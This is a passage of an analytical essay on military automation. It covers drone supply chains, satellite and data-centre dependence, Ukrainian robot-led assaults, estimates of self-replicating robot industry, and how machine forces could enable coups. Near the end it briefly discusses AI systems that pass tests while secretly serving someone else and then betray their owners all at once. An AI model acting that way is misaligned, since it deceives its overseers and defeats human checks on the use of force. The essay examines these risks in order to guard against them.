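An army that uses up 300,000 small drones a month needs 1.2 million motors, four per drone. A typical motor has 14 small magnets, so those motors contain almost 17 million magnets. The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than 90% of the world's high-strength rare-earth magnets and over three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries. Those figures are for 2024 and cover all uses, from cars to wind turbines. They show that drone makers have few suppliers outside China, but they don't measure how much of any army's drone fleet is Chinese.

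China has used this position. CSIS lists its ban on selling key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine among the pressures that shaped Ukrainian companies' drone development. In October 2024, Beijing sanctioned Skydio, America's best-known maker of small drones, after it sold some to Taiwan. Skydio relied on a Chinese battery supplier, and for months it rationed customers to one battery per drone. The drones still worked, but customers couldn't keep them flying all day by swapping batteries.

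In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some carmakers in other countries briefly stopped production. Exports recovered within months as officials issued more licences. A drone maker with six months of magnets in stock would hardly have noticed, but one that ordered parts weekly might have had to stop production.

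Controls on parts therefore work slowly and can be evaded. They don't affect drones that crews already have, and traders can send small, cheap components through third countries. American controls are evaded too, as the Nvidia computer in the wreckage of the Russian drone from Zaporizhzhia shows. A few thousand chips are much easier to buy through intermediaries than 17 million magnets a month, so controls probably have the most effect on the parts that a force uses in the largest numbers.

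Manufacturers can move assembly home more easily than they can replace imported materials. A Ukrainian factory can wind its own motors and solder its own circuit boards, but the motors may still contain Chinese magnets and the boards will almost certainly carry imported chips. Production takes longer to set up at each earlier stage of the supply chain, from motors to magnets to refined metal, and each stage employs different specialists.

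### Data centres and satellites

Terminal guidance needs no outside service once the drone is flying, but decision-support systems such as Maven and Delta need servers, power, cooling, data links and staff to look after them. An operator who approves a Hornet's target over Starlink relies on thousands of satellites and the company that runs them.

Attackers and accidents have both disrupted such services. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers wiped the software from tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military also used. Western governments blamed Russia. The satellite was undamaged, but its owner, Viasat, had to send nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

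On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed its own internal software. Brovdi, Ukraine's drone commander, said the service was down along the whole front. The fault cut off every Starlink user at once, whereas when one Global Hawk breaks down, the others keep flying. Availability doesn't account for this difference, so a system with one outage of that length a year would still be rated 99.97% available, far better than any aircraft.

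Data centres are also physical targets. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack in 2022 targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before the invasion so that officials could copy state data to servers abroad, and in 2023 it allowed the same for parts of Delta. Storing data abroad protects it from missiles but makes Ukraine more dependent on foreign companies, undersea cables and satellites to reach it.

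These failures mostly cut people off from weapons. A drone that picked its own targets could have carried on during the Starlink outage, unlike one that waited for an operator's approval over Starlink. A force can therefore depend less on satellites by giving drones more authority to pick targets. Alternatively, it can keep human approval working with a second network or local servers, but then it has more equipment to maintain.

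### Which work has gone

Sorting the tasks by what has happened to them gives a mixed picture.

| Task | What automation has done | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a small drone's final approach | Removed, on drones with terminal guidance | Nobody |
| Flying a Reaper's take-off and landing | Removed most hand flying and moved the crew to the rear | A distant crew that supervises |
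| Connecting a fuel hose on the receiving ship | Removed, in tests | Nobody; the supplying ship still has a crew |
| Routine repairs at sea | Moved to port, or into the design | Dockyard workers and engineers |
| Arming, loading and refuelling | Changed little | Crews, mechanics and dockworkers |
| Retraining recognition models and updating software | Added | Engineers and people who label images |
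| Running satellite links and servers | Added | Mostly companies |

The tasks that automation has fully taken over are mostly steering and a few repetitive connections, which machines do well because the conditions vary little. Arming and repair vary a great deal, since a mechanic has to work out what is wrong before fixing it and may need to improvise a part. Most of the change has been to move people to the rear. A pilot, for example, is safer in Nevada than beside a runway in range of Iranian missiles.

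Moving work to the rear has drawbacks that don't show up in crew numbers. An engineer in San Diego has only sensor data and can't hear a pump start to fail, as an engineer on board could. Work in the rear also tends to collect in a few workshops, factories and data centres, which are more worthwhile targets for an enemy's missiles than a single drone crew.

Whether automation has reduced total labour is a separate question from whether it has removed people from danger. Measuring total labour would require counting every hour of work per target hit, from the magnet factory to the launch point, and neither the Reaper charts nor the figure of three to six people covers all of that work. The total has probably fallen for small drones, because a crew that needs two drones instead of eight saves work at every earlier stage. There is no sign yet of a similar fall for ships, where 145 sailors look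 after a handful of vessels that are still mostly on trial.

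## Whether an armed force could do without people altogether

Ukraine has come closest to fighting without people, mainly because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Machines and their "skeleton crews" do much of the remaining work. Ukrainian units have also attacked Russian positions without infantry, but the detailed accounts of these attacks describe many people a few kilometres back.

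### Assaults without infantry

The best-documented case is the Lyptsi attack of December 2024, which the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard carried out. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), just under 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, and launched around 30 drones. Each drone had its own pilot. The crews rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points two days before the assault, which lasted an hour or two.

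That is about three people per machine. The ratio may have been lower, since 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that what seems to be the same attack used 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots.

In the operation described in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, planners had to map exact routes for the ground robots and update them almost daily, because a single rainstorm could change the terrain. The brigade's technicians program the radios and solder broken parts, and its mechanics rebuild the frames. Russian fire destroyed none of the machines, but one robot got stuck in the mud and another, with a gun turret, bogged down on the way back. After the robots finished, infantry moved in and held the position.

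People also followed the machines in later cases. In July 2025, Russian troops in the Kharkiv region surrendered to drones and ground robots, and Ukrainian infantry entered the treeline afterwards, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. In February 2026, machines killed ten Russian soldiers in a building in Kupiansk, and Ukrainian units could then enter the area (Gwara Media's *No soldiers were on battlefield*). In April, President Zelensky announced that drones and robots had captured a position without infantry for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, but the brigade in the July case had already made the same claim about its own operation.

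Robots led a much larger advance during Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps began in May 2026. *Silence, Delusion and Robots* (Axe, 2026) describes ground robots that raked up minefields, remote-controlled armoured carriers packed with mines, and heavy drones that set down small explosive robots beside Russian bunkers. The corps sent the machines first to save its infantry and engineers for close combat, where it still needed them. A commander of one of its robot units said that robots did up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuation of wounded soldiers, according to 24 Канал.

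In November, the same corps reportedly attacked near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots and no infantry. Eighteen carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were rolling bombs. Defense Express, in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, attributes these figures to Russian Telegram channels, which also say that Russian forces repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russian drones defeated the attack but expects more attempts, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

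Remotely operated robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), but the operator survives when a robot is destroyed. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited in CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* estimates that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, three or four times the government's production goal for 2026. The manufacturer sells robots, so its estimate may be high. If it is right, people would have to build, load and deliver roughly 400 to 550 robots every day.

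### What would have to run without people

An army with no soldiers could still buy its weapons from companies that employ millions of civilians. To do without people altogether, it would have to automate every step from mining raw materials to launching weapons, and defend that entire supply chain.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the civilian version of an armed force that needs no people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing even if a plague killed every human.

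| Part of the chain | What machines would have to do | What they do already |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Find, dig and purify dozens of materials | Drive trucks in some open-pit mines |
| Energy | Build, run and mend power plants and grids | Much of the routine control |
| Factories | Make every part, including chips, and build new factories | Some assembly with few or no people |
| Transport | Load, carry and unload over any ground | Carry supplies, mostly by remote control |
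| Repair | Diagnose unexpected faults and fix them | Isolated tasks |
| Software | Collect data, retrain, test and install updates | Write much of the code |
| Command | Set aims and assign forces | Propose targets and plans |

Software may be the first of an armed force's needs that people can leave to machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

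Factories are further behind, though some have run with hardly anyone inside for decades. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) reports that the Japanese company FANUC has had robots assembling other robots around the clock near Mount Fuji since 2001. But the robots assemble parts in a building that people designed for the purpose. They don't mine the metal or build the next factory, and FANUC still employs thousands of people.

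Repair looks hardest to automate because every breakdown is a little different, and general-purpose robots would help most with it. Binder reports that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. He argues that the machinery is already good enough, since people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s, and that robots have lacked only a competent controller. His argument is persuasive about arms and motors, but folding shirts doesn't show that a robot can work out why a pump is losing pressure, find a substitute for the worn seal and fit it in the dark.

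### How robots could multiply

The argument that the change could be fast starts with robots building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide this process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they call rough, published by the institute Forethought. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, in the third, very small machines do the building, and the stock of machines may double in days or weeks.

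A force without people would need the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of that stage in two ways, one of which is based on American factories. In 2022, those factories added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so they could double in about two years if they made only more factories and equipment. Better management by AI might cut that to a year.

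The other estimate begins with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to make. If it works day and night as well as a very productive person, it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. New factories would raise the doubling time to a year or two, and cheap AI labour might bring it down to about a year. Allowing for the uncertainty, the estimate is that the first doublings will take between one year and a few years.

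Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. After a little over five years, 100,000 robots would have become about 51 million.

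Binder estimates a similar speed using a different method. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth.

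These calculations cover what happens after AI can do nearly all human work, and they don't estimate when that will be. Binder says current systems aren't close. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that a population of AI systems could survive and grow without humans within five to ten years. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, thinks it could take 50 years or longer, citing slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars.

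### Bottlenecks, wear and long supply chains

Binder argues that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is useful for estimating how fast an economy can grow, but it doesn't help a ruler who wants to do without people, because after growing 20-fold the economy would need its whole present workforce again.

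Long supply chains also require extreme reliability. Suppose making a drone from ore takes 200 processes, and machines can keep each one running for a month without human help 99% of the time. If failures are independent, all 200 keep running in only 13% of months. Stocks of spare parts would cover many of the stoppages. Better machines would help even more. If each process succeeded 99.99% of the time, all 200 would keep running in 98% of months.

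A long halt in production is dangerous because robots wear out. If robots last five years and a missing part stops production, the force loses about a fifth of its robots in a year, including some of those that do repairs. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one type of factory or machine that is slow to improve could hold back everything else. Chip-making is an obvious candidate, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts. A simple drone can use older chips, which are easier to make, but the AI that runs the factories probably needs advanced ones.

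In a war, the enemy would also be bombing all this. A stock of machines that doubles every year could lose half its number every year without shrinking, provided the losses were spread evenly. Any present economy could withstand far less. But an enemy who destroyed the only plant making a certain chip would do much more harm than one who destroyed a thousand trucks.

The arguments for rapid growth are therefore stronger than the arguments that people would become unnecessary. A force that needs very few people is likely to appear well before one that needs none, and the difference between them may matter little politically.

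### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could remove it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike, but neither refusal has much effect if machines loyal to one person can do their jobs.

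Such refusals have defeated coups. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and uncooperative officials brought down the government they had installed within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

Binder adds that governments have needed citizens as taxpayers as well as soldiers, and that rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," he writes. Automation could also upset the balance of power between states. If an automated economy doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, and a country with few people could outgun a populous one.

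A ruler wouldn't need automated mining to take power, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That means perhaps 2,000 soldiers for a few days, and stockpiled machines could last that long without a factory to resupply them.

At present, robots would make this harder. At the Lyptsi ratio of about three people per robot, 2,000 robots would need around 6,000 people, all of whom would have to go along with the plot or fail to notice it. If software steered the robots and 50 people could load and launch them, the plotters would need only those 50. The number of people per robot is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of robots.

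### How strong the check is

Soldiers often obey. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and the army still killed at least hundreds of people.

A ruler can't know in advance which commanders will refuse an order, an uncertainty that a machine force under one person's control removes. If an order has to pass through 20 commanders and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. In practice, commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but their influence on one another can encourage refusal as well as obedience. Even a refusal that doesn't stop an attack may delay it or warn its targets.

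Armies also use their independence to overthrow elected governments. A force of obedient machines couldn't mutiny against a lawful president, which is an advantage. But they would still obey a president who cancelled the next election, so the advantage depends on who can command them and whether anyone else can stop an order.

Once the soldiers have gone, a few technicians are a weak substitute as a check on a ruler. A ruler can more easily pay 50 specialists very well, guard their families and train replacements than persuade or frighten 100,000 soldiers. The specialists may be individually harder to replace, which gives them some bargaining power, but many of them wouldn't know whom the weapons would be used against. Someone who makes magnets, for example, can't tell whether they will go into a drone used against a foreign army or against a crowd at home.

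Perhaps machines could refuse unlawful orders themselves. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI systems follow the law. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A machine built to follow the law wouldn't give in to threats, and might refuse an unlawful order to shoot that a frightened conscript would obey.

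But as with Arkin's ethical governor, whoever controls the software can delete the rule. In the United States, the government itself would probably have to require the refusal, since NSPM-11 bars suppliers from blocking the use of systems that American forces depend on. During a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful commander, and the software would need some way to choose between them. A system might also pass its tests while secretly serving someone else, a danger that Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties. Every copy of that system would betray its owners at once, without having to be won over individually as soldiers are.

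Building software to refuse some orders is worthwhile, but it works as a check only if several institutions share control of the software. For instance, an armed force could require approval from both a court and a legislative committee before anyone changes the rules on domestic use. Keeping enough people in the launch crews is a cruder safeguard, but outsiders can verify it much more easily.

### Withholding support and stopping an attack

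Most people who keep weapons working, such as the sailors who reload a ship's gun, can prevent later attacks by refusing to work, but they can't stop an attack already under way. How soon a refusal takes effect depends on the job.

| Who refuses | Attacks not yet launched | A weapon already on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with a working link | Stops that attack | Can call it off |
| Crew that arms and launches | Stops launches from that site at once | No effect |
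| Mechanics | Fewer machines ready after days or weeks | No effect |
| Software engineers | Recognition gets worse as conditions change | No effect, unless they control an off switch that still works |
| Factory workers and parts suppliers | Fewer weapons once stocks run out | No effect |

A force that has 30,000 drones stockpiled and uses 1,000 a day can keep attacking for 30 days after every drone factory stops. A mechanic who learns that the drones are hitting a hospital can stop repairing them the same day, but those already in the air will still arrive, and those on the launch rails may need no repairs for weeks.

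The launch crew is an intermediate case. An engineer who refuses to attach the explosive prevents an attack, and may be the last person able to. But the crew often doesn't know the target, and so can't judge whether a particular attack is lawful. A refusal to arm anything, like a labor strike, stops lawful attacks along with unlawful ones.

A force could also use robots to load, launch and repair every drone, but require an officer to approve each target over a working link before any attack. It would have almost no upkeep dependence and complete decision dependence. The people it might target would be better protected from mistaken strikes than those facing a force with 10,000 mechanics and no reviewer, but the public would be less well protected from misuse of the force by the officer's superiors.

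### Signs of a force that sustains itself

Several developments would be visible from outside, at least in part. They don't have to happen in this order.

- Robots take a position and hold it for a month, with no infantry following and no technician coming forward.
- One person supervises dozens of ground robots in an assault, and the total number of people behind them falls below one per machine.
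- A depot charges, arms and launches drones for weeks without staff.
- Robots recover damaged machines from the field and repair faults that nobody planned for.
- Software collects its own data from the front, and retrains and installs its own updates without an engineer's approval.
- A factory turns raw materials into complete drones, motors and batteries included, and mends its own equipment for a year.
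- Robots build a second factory of that kind, and a chip plant to supply it.
- The whole chain keeps working while an enemy attacks it.

Depots that run without staff deserve the closest attention from anyone worried about coups, because a ruler with full warehouses could use them long before robots can build a chip plant. An army could introduce them for good reasons, such as keeping crews away from Russian drones, and the change might look like an ordinary improvement in logistics. Legislators could ask each year for the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate for the force to operate for two weeks.
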